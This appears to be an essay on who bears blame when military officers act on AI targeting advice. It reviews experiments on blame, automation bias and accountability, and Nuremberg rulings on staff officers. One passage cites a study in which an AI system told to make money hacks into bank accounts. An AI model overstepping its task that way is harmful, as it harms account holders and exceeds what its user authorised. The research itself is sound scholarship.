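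The model's opacity gives the commander almost no excuse for the first decision, which was to adopt the workflow. He could have asked how often the model misdated reports, who would read the originals, and what would happen to nominations that nobody had time to check, all without seeing inside the model. If he asked none of these questions, he is to blame for adopting a dangerous workflow, even if it has not yet led to a mistaken killing.

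If he did ask, adopting the model may have been the right decision despite the later deaths. Suppose his staff used to misdate one report in 30, and tests showed that the model misdated one in 50. With the same number of strikes and the same checks, the switch would make fatal mistakes of this kind less likely. That justification no longer holds if he used the time saved to approve three times as many targets.

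It is harder to say whether a commander who is to blame for a careless workflow is also to blame for the strike that results. Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes three positions: culpable ignorance is no excuse for the later act, a partial excuse, or a full one. Suppose two commanders adopt the same careless workflow, and one hits a shelter while the other, by luck, hits only real depots. If culpable ignorance is a full excuse, they are equally to blame, because each answers only for the workflow. Blaming the first commander more requires accepting that luck can affect how much blame a person deserves. Smith concluded in 1983 that the no-excuse and partial-excuse positions both depend on this, and she now thinks no available argument supports them.

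This problem arises only if the commander didn't know, when he approved the strike, that nobody had read the three reports. If he believed that an officer had read them, because the workflow was supposed to ensure it, any blame is for how he set up and supervised the workflow. But if he knew that nobody had read them and the strike could have waited, he took a new risk with people's lives when he approved it, and he is directly to blame for the strike. The same is true of an officer who took over the headquarters last week. He isn't to blame for his predecessor's decision to adopt the workflow, but if he knows that the reports go unread and approves the strike anyway, he is to blame for approving it.

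## How observers blame those who follow or reject AI advice

Other people will judge a commander who acts on a model's recommendation, and their judgement may matter more to his career than the blame he deserves. They may include court-martial panels, promotion boards and politicians at a hearing. Researchers have run experiments on how people make such judgements, though mostly about investors, drivers and doctors.

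Advice can be good or bad, and people can follow or reject it, which gives four cases. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) covered all four, and its participants could punish real decision-makers at their own expense. Most of the other evidence on rejected advice comes from medicine, where researchers ask members of the public to imagine they are jurors in a malpractice case. Examples are *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and a study of radiologists described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The patient is always harmed in these malpractice cases, so the jurors only judge doctors who followed bad advice or rejected good advice.

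| Case | Example from the warehouse | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice, followed | The model warns of families inside, and the commander calls off the strike | Leib and colleagues |
| Bad advice, followed | The model calls the shelter a depot, and he approves the strike | Leib and colleagues; Tobia and colleagues; Brown University |
| Good advice, rejected | The model warns of families inside, and he strikes anyway | Leib and colleagues; Tobia and colleagues; Brown University |
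| Bad advice, rejected | The model calls the shelter a depot, and he refuses to strike | Leib and colleagues |

"Good" advice means different things in the two kinds of experiment. In the work by Leib and her co-authors, good advice is generous and bad advice is selfish, and everyone involved can tell which is which. In the medical cases, good advice is correct and bad advice is mistaken. The warehouse commander's problem is like the medical cases, because the estimate he received was false.

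### Punishing people who took selfish advice

Leib and colleagues had 51 people write short texts urging a selfish choice or a more generous one, and had the language model GPT-4 write texts from comparable instructions. Another 60 people then chose between taking 100 points (worth £4) for themselves and taking 60 while giving 40 to a United Nations scheme that offsets carbon emissions. Some read advice from a person, some read advice from GPT-4, and some had no advice.

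The main participants were 633 evaluators, a representative sample of the US population. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. The evaluators knew what the advice had recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it, but did not read the advice itself. Each evaluator judged all ten combinations of advice and behaviour. The researchers randomly chose a tenth of the evaluators and carried out one decision from each.

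The table gives the average number of points, out of 20, that evaluators spent on punishment.

| Advice received | After a selfish choice | After a generous choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 1.92 |
| Selfish, from a person | 4.35 | 2.24 |
| Selfish, from GPT-4 | 4.33 | 2.21 |
| Generous, from a person | 6.21 | about 1.7 |
| Generous, from GPT-4 | 6.03 | 1.74 |

Observers' judgements depended far more on whether people behaved selfishly or generously than on the advice they had received. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in a result one factor accounts for after setting other factors aside, was 0.195 for selfish versus generous behaviour. Among the selfish choices, it was only 0.022 for having received selfish advice and 0.010 for having received generous advice.

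Advice still changed the punishment for a selfish choice. The average fine was about 65p with no advice, 52p after selfish advice (about a fifth less) and 73p after generous advice (about 13 per cent more).

Whether the advice came from a person or from GPT-4 made almost no difference. For people who followed selfish advice, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.34 to 0.30 points, so any real difference is likely to be less than about a third of a point out of 20. The lack of a clear difference is therefore probably not due to too small a sample.

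The evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). The average was 27. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for GPT-4. After generous advice, the figures were 37.5 and 35.0. When the decision-maker had rejected the advice, the average was between 16 and 19, whoever had written it. The evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, but the effect was tiny (a partial eta squared of 0.002 to 0.004) and the analysis was not planned in advance.

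Leib and colleagues suggest several reasons why this small shift in responsibility did not affect punishment. Evaluators had to pay to punish, and the punishment task directed their attention to the decision-maker alone, whereas the responsibility scale made them think about the adviser as well. Their simplest explanation, that a difference of two points on a 100-point scale is too small to affect a fine, may be the best.

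When people rejected selfish advice and chose generously, evaluators punished them slightly more than people who had made the same choice without advice. But evaluators could only take points away, so the experiment can't show whether observers give credit to someone who resists bad advice. They might well credit a commander who refused to bomb the shelter.

These results are relevant to the worry that armies could buy software to protect their officers from blame. Following bad advice protected people a little, but advice from a captain would have protected them just as much. The experiment differs from the warehouse case, though, because its decision-makers knew exactly what their choice would do, while the warehouse commander was misled about the facts. Observers might excuse an honest mistake much more readily than a selfish choice that someone else recommended.

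### How much blame the machine takes

Observers can also blame the machine. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that gave information by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. In different versions, the assistant was active or inactive, and the car crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were each responsible, on a sliding scale from −100 to 100.

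When there was a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible and the assistant 47 points more responsible if the assistant was active. They still placed most of the responsibility on the driver, who scored 68 points above the assistant. When the car avoided the crash, the assistant's rating rose by 137 points and roughly matched the driver's. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Most participants described the assistant as a tool, though they held it partly responsible.

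This is some evidence for Elish's suggestion that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. The active assistant's rating was 86 points higher when the car avoided a crash than when it crashed, whereas the driver's hardly changed. If people reacted the same way to targeting software, an army might credit the software for successes and blame its officers for failures. But the driver also received less blame when the assistant was active, which Elish's account would not predict.

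In a second study, Longin and colleagues gave 194 people the crash story with an ordinary warning device that did not use AI. They concluded that people share responsibility with an AI assistant but not with a plain tool. The tool's responsibility rating did not rise when it was active, which is good evidence that people don't hold it responsible. The evidence about the driver is weaker, because his rating fell by 17 points. The main statistical test did not count this fall as significant, but the confidence interval runs from about 6 to 29 points. The AI label may therefore have lowered the driver's rating by only about 11 points more than the plain tool did, on a 200-point scale, and the study was too small to measure that difference precisely.

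Observers can blame an AI system more than its user when the system chooses the harmful act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. The user had asked for something harmless and did not know how the system would do it. A commander who approves a named target has chosen much more of what follows, so observers would probably blame the software less.

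Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants in total, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In the stories, a human and a machine each contributed to a harm, and the researchers varied whether each had broken a norm. Participants blamed whichever had broken one, and the effect was much the same for humans and machines. In the third study, blaming one of them more meant blaming the other less. However, the human and the machine acted independently and neither advised the other, so the results do not show how people judge an officer who approved a machine's recommendation.

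### Doctors who overrule the machine

Tobia and colleagues told mock jurors about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version. The jurors rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. They were a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults, surveyed in March 2020, and the analysis covered the 1,356 who passed the researchers' checks.

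*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 repeat of the experiment with 1,202 Americans. The table compares the jurors' average ratings of the decision, where a higher rating means more reasonable.

| What the doctor did | Dose the patient received | US, 2020 | US, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
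| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Followed advice to give the unusual dose | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, a doctor who gave the dose the AI recommended scored 1.22 points higher than one who overruled the AI to give the same dose, whether that dose was standard or unusual. These effects are fairly large. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference as a multiple of the typical spread between individual ratings, was 0.76 for the standard dose and 0.67 for the unusual one. Doctors who gave the standard dose also scored 0.68 points higher than those who gave the unusual one, whether or not they had followed the AI.

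The jurors therefore cared about whether the treatment was standard and whether the AI had recommended it. A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose met neither criterion. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the doctor could meet only one, so accepting or rejecting the advice had less effect on how jurors judged him.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the direction was the same, but the advantage of following the AI shrank from 1.22 points to 0.42. Slight differences in how the two surveys worded their questions may explain part of the drop. The public may also have become less inclined to assume that a medical AI is right. Either way, the 2020 figures probably overstate how much an AI recommendation now protects the person who follows it.

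The same researchers also surveyed 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts, so physicians there have much of the influence that jurors have in the United States. Like the Americans, the physicians thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice (5.31) than to accept it (6.03). Overall, they rated the doctor's decisions about two-thirds of a point more reasonable than the American public did.

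None of these versions has a doctor working without an AI system, so they cannot show whether having one increases or reduces blame overall. The radiology study included that comparison. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his co-authors presented more than 1,300 people with lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, which in one case was bleeding in the brain. In that case, according to Brown University, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had detected it.

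So disagreeing with a correct AI hurt the radiologist far more than agreeing with a mistaken one helped him. If about 260 people judged each version, chance could easily explain the difference between 56 and 50 per cent, but is very unlikely to explain the rise to nearly 75. Hindsight may explain part of that rise. The jurors knew that the bleed was there, so the AI's alert looked obviously right to them, but the radiologist had to decide without knowing whether it was a false alarm.

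Information about the AI's errors made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. Among those who read that both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half sided with the patient, compared with a third when participants were also told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bernstein thinks many people assume AI gets everything right, and says they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. A commander who struck a building despite a model's warning would have a similar reason to show how often its warnings had been wrong.

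A follow-up study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, examined how the radiologist's workflow affected blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* attributes the study to a team from Brown, Seton Hall and Penn State, and the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives a sample of 282. In every version the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 per cent of mock jurors found him at fault if he had read the scan once, but only 53 per cent if he had read it twice. Since the second reading did not help the patient, jurors seem to have given him credit for visible effort. This suggests that a commander who had someone open the intelligence reports would receive less blame even if the check failed.

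If observers judged commanders as these jurors judged doctors, an officer's reputation would suffer more if he overruled a model that turned out to be right than if he followed one that turned out to be wrong. An officer worried about his reputation would therefore have a reason to agree with the model. That would be dangerous in a headquarters whose model mostly nominates targets, because agreeing usually means striking. If the model also produced warnings, the same incentive would make officers reluctant to override them, which would protect civilians.

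Real malpractice cases may soon test these findings. The body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims naming AI use as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

### The experiment nobody has run on commanders

No published experiment seems to have asked people to judge a commander who followed or overrode an AI system's advice. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) is probably the nearest. It reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, which varied how autonomously a military system acted and measured how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. Civilian deaths are a relevant harm here, but a system's degree of autonomy differs from whether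 an officer agreed with its recommendation and whether the recommendation was correct.

Other military experiments are about delegation. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read a version of Sparrow's thought experiment, in which a general's pilot, either human or AI, bombs surrendering soldiers without orders. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a survey of Americans about a choice between remote-controlled and autonomous drones, but it measures support for the weapons, not blame. *Is Morality a Convenience?*, which was on the programme of an April 2026 conference, examines how feeling threatened affects whom Americans consider morally responsible for civilian deaths in AI-enabled warfare.

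One older experiment, *AI in the Sky*, suggests that the medical results may not fully apply to war. Participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent that had to choose between launching a strike, which might kill a child, and cancelling it, which might allow a terrorist attack. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports that these participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either choice. A commander who rejects a nominated target could therefore face harsh criticism if that target later kills his own soldiers, even though holding fire would rarely violate the law of war.

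The stakes in the existing experiments are also low or imaginary. A selfish choice in the study by Leib and colleagues cost a charity £1.60, and the doctors who received harsh sentences in the medical studies were fictional. People who will fine a stranger 50p may react quite differently to a strike that has killed more than a hundred children. Anger might lead them to ignore the advice, or to look harder for someone else to blame.

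The raters were mostly civilians, whereas American courts-martial use panels of service members. Officers know what working in a headquarters at night is like and might sympathise with a fellow officer, as the German physicians did with a fellow doctor. Or they might be stricter, because they know which checks the commander skipped. The raters also judged the case after reading a few paragraphs, without hearing witnesses or discussing it with one another.

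Raters in an experiment also have nothing to gain or lose from the person they judge. A commander's superior often does, especially if he set the pace himself, and he may prefer to blame the commander or nobody. Officers learn from their superiors whether overruling the model counts as good judgement or obstruction, and a short written case can't reproduce that pressure.

Most of the experiments ask about only one or two possible culprits. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of AI-assisted legal decisions, lists four: the human reviewer, the developer, the institution and the AI system. A participant who can choose only between a commander and a model cannot blame the headquarters for allowing too little time.

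A better experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could write the four versions of the warehouse case set out at the start, each with either a language model or a human analyst as the adviser, and add a version with no adviser. They could ask serving officers and civilians how much they blamed the commander, the adviser, the staff and the superior who set the pace. Recruiting enough officers would be harder. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a modest difference between two groups (Cohen's d of 0.3) would require about 175 people in each group, or roughly 1,400 for the eight versions with an adviser. Tacconelli and colleagues recruited 248 physicians at four university hospitals. Researchers would need considerably fewer officers if each one judged every version, as the evaluators did in Leib and colleagues' study.

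## Whether shared responsibility makes people less careful with advice

Observers tend to judge people a little more leniently when they followed bad advice, and more harshly when they rejected good advice. An officer who knows this may start to treat a model's recommendation as protection from blame. Dobos and colleagues describe the fear behind much writing on military AI, which is that soldiers have less incentive to take care the more they can blame their technological aides when something goes wrong. The fear is plausible, but it combines several claims about why an officer might stop checking the model's recommendations, and each claim needs different evidence.

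### Three mechanisms

Suppose a major on the night shift is reviewing the warehouse estimate before it goes to the commander. He may feel that the assessment is partly the model's work and not bother to open the three reports. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems could weaken a user's sense of moral agency in this way. If so, the major would check less even when nobody could find out.

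Alternatively, he may feel fully responsible but expect others to blame him less. If the building turns out to be a shelter, he can point to the recommendation and hope his superiors go easier on him.

Or he may doubt the estimate and forward it anyway, because he expects more trouble for rejecting a real depot on his own judgement than for passing on a recommendation that proved wrong. He might still read the reports closely when he wanted to reject a target but skip them when he was content to approve it, so the strikes that go ahead would get the least checking.

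| Mechanism | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| He feels less responsible | Officers who feel less responsible open fewer reports, even when their decisions are anonymous | They feel less responsible but check just as much |
| He expects cover | Officers open fewer reports when they learn that following the model will count in their favour | The promise of leniency changes nothing |
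| He fears overriding | Officers reject fewer bad nominations when superiors review only the rejections | They reject as many as before |

An officer may also check the model's advice less because it is usually right. The Central Command personnel who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike may have trusted the software without thinking about blame. To separate the effect of shared responsibility from that of confidence in the adviser, an experiment has to keep the adviser's accuracy the same while changing who is responsible.

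### Felt responsibility when the options shrink

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) measured the feeling of responsibility directly. In the study, 274 people recruited online supervised a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. After each video, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the final round, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to judge.

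Afterwards, participants rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale. Those with a single option felt less responsible than the rest. The effect was large. By a standard conversion of the test statistic, the number of options accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation in the ranked answers. Participants with one option also felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation.

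Faas and colleagues found no significant differences among the groups with two, four or six options. They may have missed small ones, because they chose a sample size suited to medium-sized effects. Still, software can apparently remove many options without much affecting how responsible people feel, as long as it leaves them a real choice.

It is unclear whether participants with one option passed some responsibility to the AI or only felt less of it themselves. The paper's abstract reports that participants' views of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

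The experiment doesn't show that feeling less responsible made anyone careless. Participants gave their ratings after the crash, so these may not match what they felt while deciding. The group with one option decided faster, but it had fewer options to compare, and the researchers did not measure how closely anyone studied the drone's instruments. Participants in that group also had good reason to feel less responsible, because they could do very little.

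An officer who can only approve or reject a nomination seems to be in much the same position as a participant who was offered one action and could reject it. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call the choice between one action and none a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not rescue the drone. The officer's choice is more real, because rejecting the warehouse nomination would save the people inside. But if his headquarters treats every rejection as a failure, he may come to feel that approving is his only option.

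### Accepting advice from an adviser one can blame

If people follow advice to protect themselves from blame, they should prefer advisers who can be blamed instead. A small Australian experiment gives some evidence about this, although it was designed to study trust. Jody Gall and Christopher Stanton, in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, analysed data from 31 volunteers who guided aircraft past enemy fire in a computer game. AI teammates with equal error rates recommended routes. Some had a human face and voice, and others looked like machines. Their rank was one, two or three stars, and the player's was always two.

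Players accepted only about a fifth of the recommendations. When the teammate was human-like, the odds that players accepted its advice were about 1.5 times as high for the one-star version as for the three-star version. After each round, players rated how much the teammate was to blame for the team's errors. They blamed the three-star human-like teammate 0.62 points more than the one-star version on a seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 1.15).

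So players accepted more advice from the teammate they blamed less, the opposite of what we would expect if they were seeking cover from blame. However, the evidence is weak. The researchers found no difference between the ranks in whether players saw the teammates as leaders, so the three stars may have meant little to them. The teammates' faces also differed slightly, and with only 31 players, any of these details could have affected the results. Gall and Stanton conclude that players took more of the blame themselves when the teammate was junior, but both of their questions were about the teammate's blame, and players who blamed the teammate less may have blamed bad luck rather than themselves.

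### Cadets who kept their own judgement

All three mechanisms assume that people pay attention to the advice. Australian officer cadets apparently paid little attention to it when they had to decide whether to shoot a person shown on film. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. In the first round, 54 cadets watched clear footage, and the AI-style labels had no detectable effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help, so they blurred and darkened the film for a second group of 27. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still made no significant difference.

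The labels didn't help even on the clips where cadets most needed it. Some clips showed a man in military clothing carrying an oddly shaped camera, which many cadets evidently took for a weapon. The researchers' statistical model implies that, with clear footage, only about a third of cadets would hold fire, whether the label was right or wrong.

Cadets gave more mixed accounts of the labels. When the film was blurred and the label wrong, 45 per cent said the label had affected their decision for the worse and 22 per cent for the better. Many also said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Some may therefore have followed the labels while others reacted against them, with little effect on the average. A group of 27 is also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

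Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues did not ask the cadets how responsible they felt. They suggest that future experiments raise the stakes, partly to see whether soldiers then become more likely to shift blame to the machine. Their study shows that soldiers don't automatically defer to a decision aid, at least when they can see the target themselves and know that the labels may be wrong.

Soldiers may also respond differently from the civilians studied in most experiments. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, participants usually saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong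 AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent.

Civilian experiments may therefore overstate how readily officers defer to a machine. But the researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had heard far more about AI. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The civilians therefore had less reason to trust their own answers. The difference in deference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so skill alone is unlikely to explain it.

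The study reports no measure of felt responsibility, so it can't show that cadets resisted bad advice because they felt more responsible for the decision. It also attached no penalty to rejecting advice, and an officer who would overrule a computer in a survey might well be afraid to do so in front of his brigadier.

### Correcting the wrong adviser

Even an officer who wants to learn from a mistake may correct the wrong thing. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people who commanded five aircraft in a naval game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another how many should attack the enemy's. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, so the harm from an early mistake might not appear until much later.

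Both advisers gave imperfect advice, but the timing of the defence mattered much more to the score than the timing of the attack. After a bad game, players often launched their attack later in the next one, against the attack adviser's recommendation, and left their defensive strategy unchanged. After a good game they were much less likely to change the timing. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser.

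That may be right, but Parakh and Feigh inferred the blame from the players' moves. A player who lost may simply have become cautious and kept some aircraft in reserve, an explanation they also consider plausible. The feedback wasn't entirely delayed either, because the screen showed a running score.

If people do misplace blame like this, splitting a task among several advisers can lead them to check the wrong adviser without making them less careful overall. A headquarters might use one model to summarise reports and another to rank targets. After a mistaken strike, the staff could start double-checking the rankings while the summaries still gave the wrong dates for reports. The staff would also get much worse feedback than the players.

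### Making people answer for their decisions

If people don't check advice because they feel little responsibility or expect little blame, making them accountable should lead them to check more. Psychologists usually define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's decisions to others. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested it as a way to reduce that bias with two groups of people.

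The best-known test followed in 2000, when Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied students doing a simulated flight task with an automated aid. They counted omission errors, in which students missed a problem because the aid didn't report it, and commission errors, in which students followed the aid although better information contradicted it. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors. Having to answer for narrower parts of the task, such as response speed, did not have the same effect.

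This is direct evidence that accountability can make people more careful with a machine's advice, but the effect depends on what they have to account for. If a headquarters records how many nominations each officer clears in an hour, it holds him accountable for speed, and he may feel closely supervised yet have no extra reason to open a report.

Results for professional pilots were mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But in a later analysis of the data, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors.

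Pilots already answer for their flying, so one more reminder from an experimenter may have added little. Officers might react the same way to another memo about responsibility. The finding about felt accountability is the closest of these results to the first mechanism, because it links feeling accountable with checking among professionals. But it is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more without one causing the other.

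Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, writes that most research on accountability has studied interactions between people. Much of the advice on how to design accountability therefore comes from experiments without machines.

### Accounting for the process or the outcome

A superior can ask an officer to justify how he made a decision or how it turned out. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that people think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached the decision than in a particular result.

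Asking an officer about his process should work better than judging him only by the result, because he controls whether he opens the reports but not whether the warehouse is really a depot. If his superiors will ask what he read, reading the reports helps him however the strike turns out. If they care only about the result, he may feel more pressure without learning what to do about it, and after a bad strike he has a strong motive to defend his decision instead of examining it. Asking about the process also fits the legal rule that a court should not judge a commander with hindsight.

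The timing of the notice of review matters for a similar reason. An officer who first hears about a review after approving the strike can only look for arguments in his favour.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people combined several clues into a judgement. Accountability for the process gave better results than accountability for the outcome when each clue counted separately, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Comparing the dates on three reports is a simple task in this sense. Deciding whether lorries, guards and a new fence together indicate a depot is closer to the complex kind, so an officer who has to explain each step may not judge it any better.

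*Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies had to justify themselves. They did not always emphasise the most accurate information as a result, and could be drawn towards whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. A major who answers to a general known to like a fast pace has the same incentive to favour what the general will accept. Lerner and Tetlock advise keeping the audience's views unknown, which is hard in a headquarters where everyone knows what the general wants. Using a reviewer from outside the chain of command would come closer to meeting that condition.

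*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, also points out blind spots in the research that favours asking about the process. In practice, the process can become a ritual. If a form asks whether the officer opened the reports, he can open all three without reading them and truthfully tick the box. A reviewer would learn more by picking a few estimates at random and asking the officer what was in the reports.

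Badly designed accountability could even strengthen the third mechanism. If officers must write a paragraph to justify rejecting a recommendation but can approve one with a click, anyone in a hurry will approve. Such a rule makes officers answer for overruling the model but not for agreeing with it, even though it may look like a safeguard against arbitrary decisions. Reviewers should ask the same questions about approvals and rejections.

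### An experiment with officers

The first mechanism has the most direct support, but separate studies support its separate steps. Faas and colleagues showed that people feel less responsible when software leaves them almost no choice, and Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable checked more. None of these experiments lowered people's sense of responsibility and then observed less checking.

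The student experiment comes closest to a causal test of carelessness, but it can't separate the first mechanism from the second. Students who expect to justify themselves may feel more responsible, or they may just expect more blame if they get it wrong. The only other support for the idea that people take less care because they expect to be shielded from blame is an inference from the experiment by Leib and colleagues, in which observers were slightly lenient. It is unclear whether an officer would expect such leniency, or check less because of it.

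The idea that people follow advice because they fear blame for overriding it is also an inference, drawn mainly from mock jurors' harsh treatment of doctors who rejected an AI system's advice. It is probably the most realistic of the three explanations in an army, where superiors write an officer's performance reports. But none of the papers on the five recent experiments with drones, games and cadets mentions asking participants what blame they expected for following or rejecting advice.

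Serving officers could settle most of this in a simulated headquarters. Each would review 20 machine-drafted target estimates, some with a planted error such as a wrong date, and could open the reports behind them. The software would be equally accurate for everyone. Researchers would assign the officers at random to four groups:

- **Anonymous.** Nobody can connect an officer with his decisions. For half of the estimates he decides alone, and for the other half he is one of three people who must approve.
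- **Cover.** Superiors may review any decision, and the officers know that having followed the model will count in their favour.
- **Rejections only.** Superiors review rejections but not approvals.
- **Equal review.** Superiors may review any decision, and will ask what the officer checked before they learn how the strike turned out.

The researchers would record which reports each officer opened and which planted errors he caught. Before he learned any results, they would also ask him how responsible he felt and how much blame he expected. If anonymous officers felt less responsible and opened fewer reports when they shared the decision, that would support the first mechanism, since they had no blame to fear. The second would gain support if officers in the cover group checked less than those under equal review. If officers in the rejections-only group approved more bad targets than those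 under equal review, particularly targets they privately doubted, that would support the third.

The experiment could be run with about 230 officers, close to the number of cadets in the West Point study, if each officer received 20 estimates. That would allow four groups of about 57, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 per cent in the share of estimates that officers check. This assumes that each officer's decisions are moderately alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.3). If each officer received only one estimate, each group would need about 170 officers.

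Making the blame real would be harder. An officer who knows that a psychologist will read his answers has little to fear from overruling a computer. Running the experiment within a regular training exercise, with the officers' own superiors as reviewers, would be a better test. The army would have to agree that nobody's career could suffer for what he did, and hiding that promise from the officers until afterwards would need careful ethical review.

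## What staff officers answer for when they forward machine-drafted estimates

Staff officers gather information, draft documents and advise, and the commander decides. Ringquist and Thompson write that staff officers must give the commander unbiased information. If a major forwards a language model's draft as his own estimate, and the building described in it as a warehouse turns out to be a shelter, he has misinformed the commander, even though he had no authority to order a strike.

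According to Harvard Law School's *Transcript for NMT 7*, defence counsel in the Hostage case argued in February 1948 that a chief of staff, the officer who runs a commander's staff, had nothing to answer for. They compared him to a court clerk, whom nobody would blame if the sentence he wrote out proved unjust.

### The chiefs of staff at Nuremberg

The court acquitted both chiefs of staff in that case. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, Hermann Foertsch, chief of staff of the army group that occupied south-east Europe, supplied the information for his commanders' decisions and distributed some of their orders, including one that set a reprisal ratio of 100 Serbs for each German killed. Kurt von Geitner, chief of staff in Serbia, signed or initialled orders to shoot hostages that his commander had already decided on. He said he had approved only their form.

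According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), the judges had no doubt that Foertsch knew of unlawful killings, but they held that "mere knowledge" was not enough to make him guilty. He had to have ordered the crimes, abetted them or taken a consenting part in them. He had tried to get some of the orders withdrawn.

Eight months later, in the High Command case, another American tribunal refused to treat these acquittals as a general immunity for staff officers. It held that a staff officer commits a crime if he turns a criminal idea into a military order, or personally sees that the order reaches the units that will carry it out. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) reports that several of the accused testified that they had softened orders in the interests of legality. The tribunal reasoned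 that men with that much influence over the text could also have used it for other ends, so they were not "mere transcribers of orders".

The judges who tried Otto Woehler, chief of staff of the German 11th Army, did not hold him responsible for an order to kill captured Soviet political officers. He knew that the army was carrying it out, but nobody proved that he had helped to pass it on. The judges did hold him responsible for an order he had signed to shoot civilians who were "sufficiently suspect" of sabotage or partisan activity. Woehler claimed that this order did not mean what it said. According to *Law Reports Vol 12*, the judges disbelieved him and added that if the wording was wrong, it was his job to correct it.

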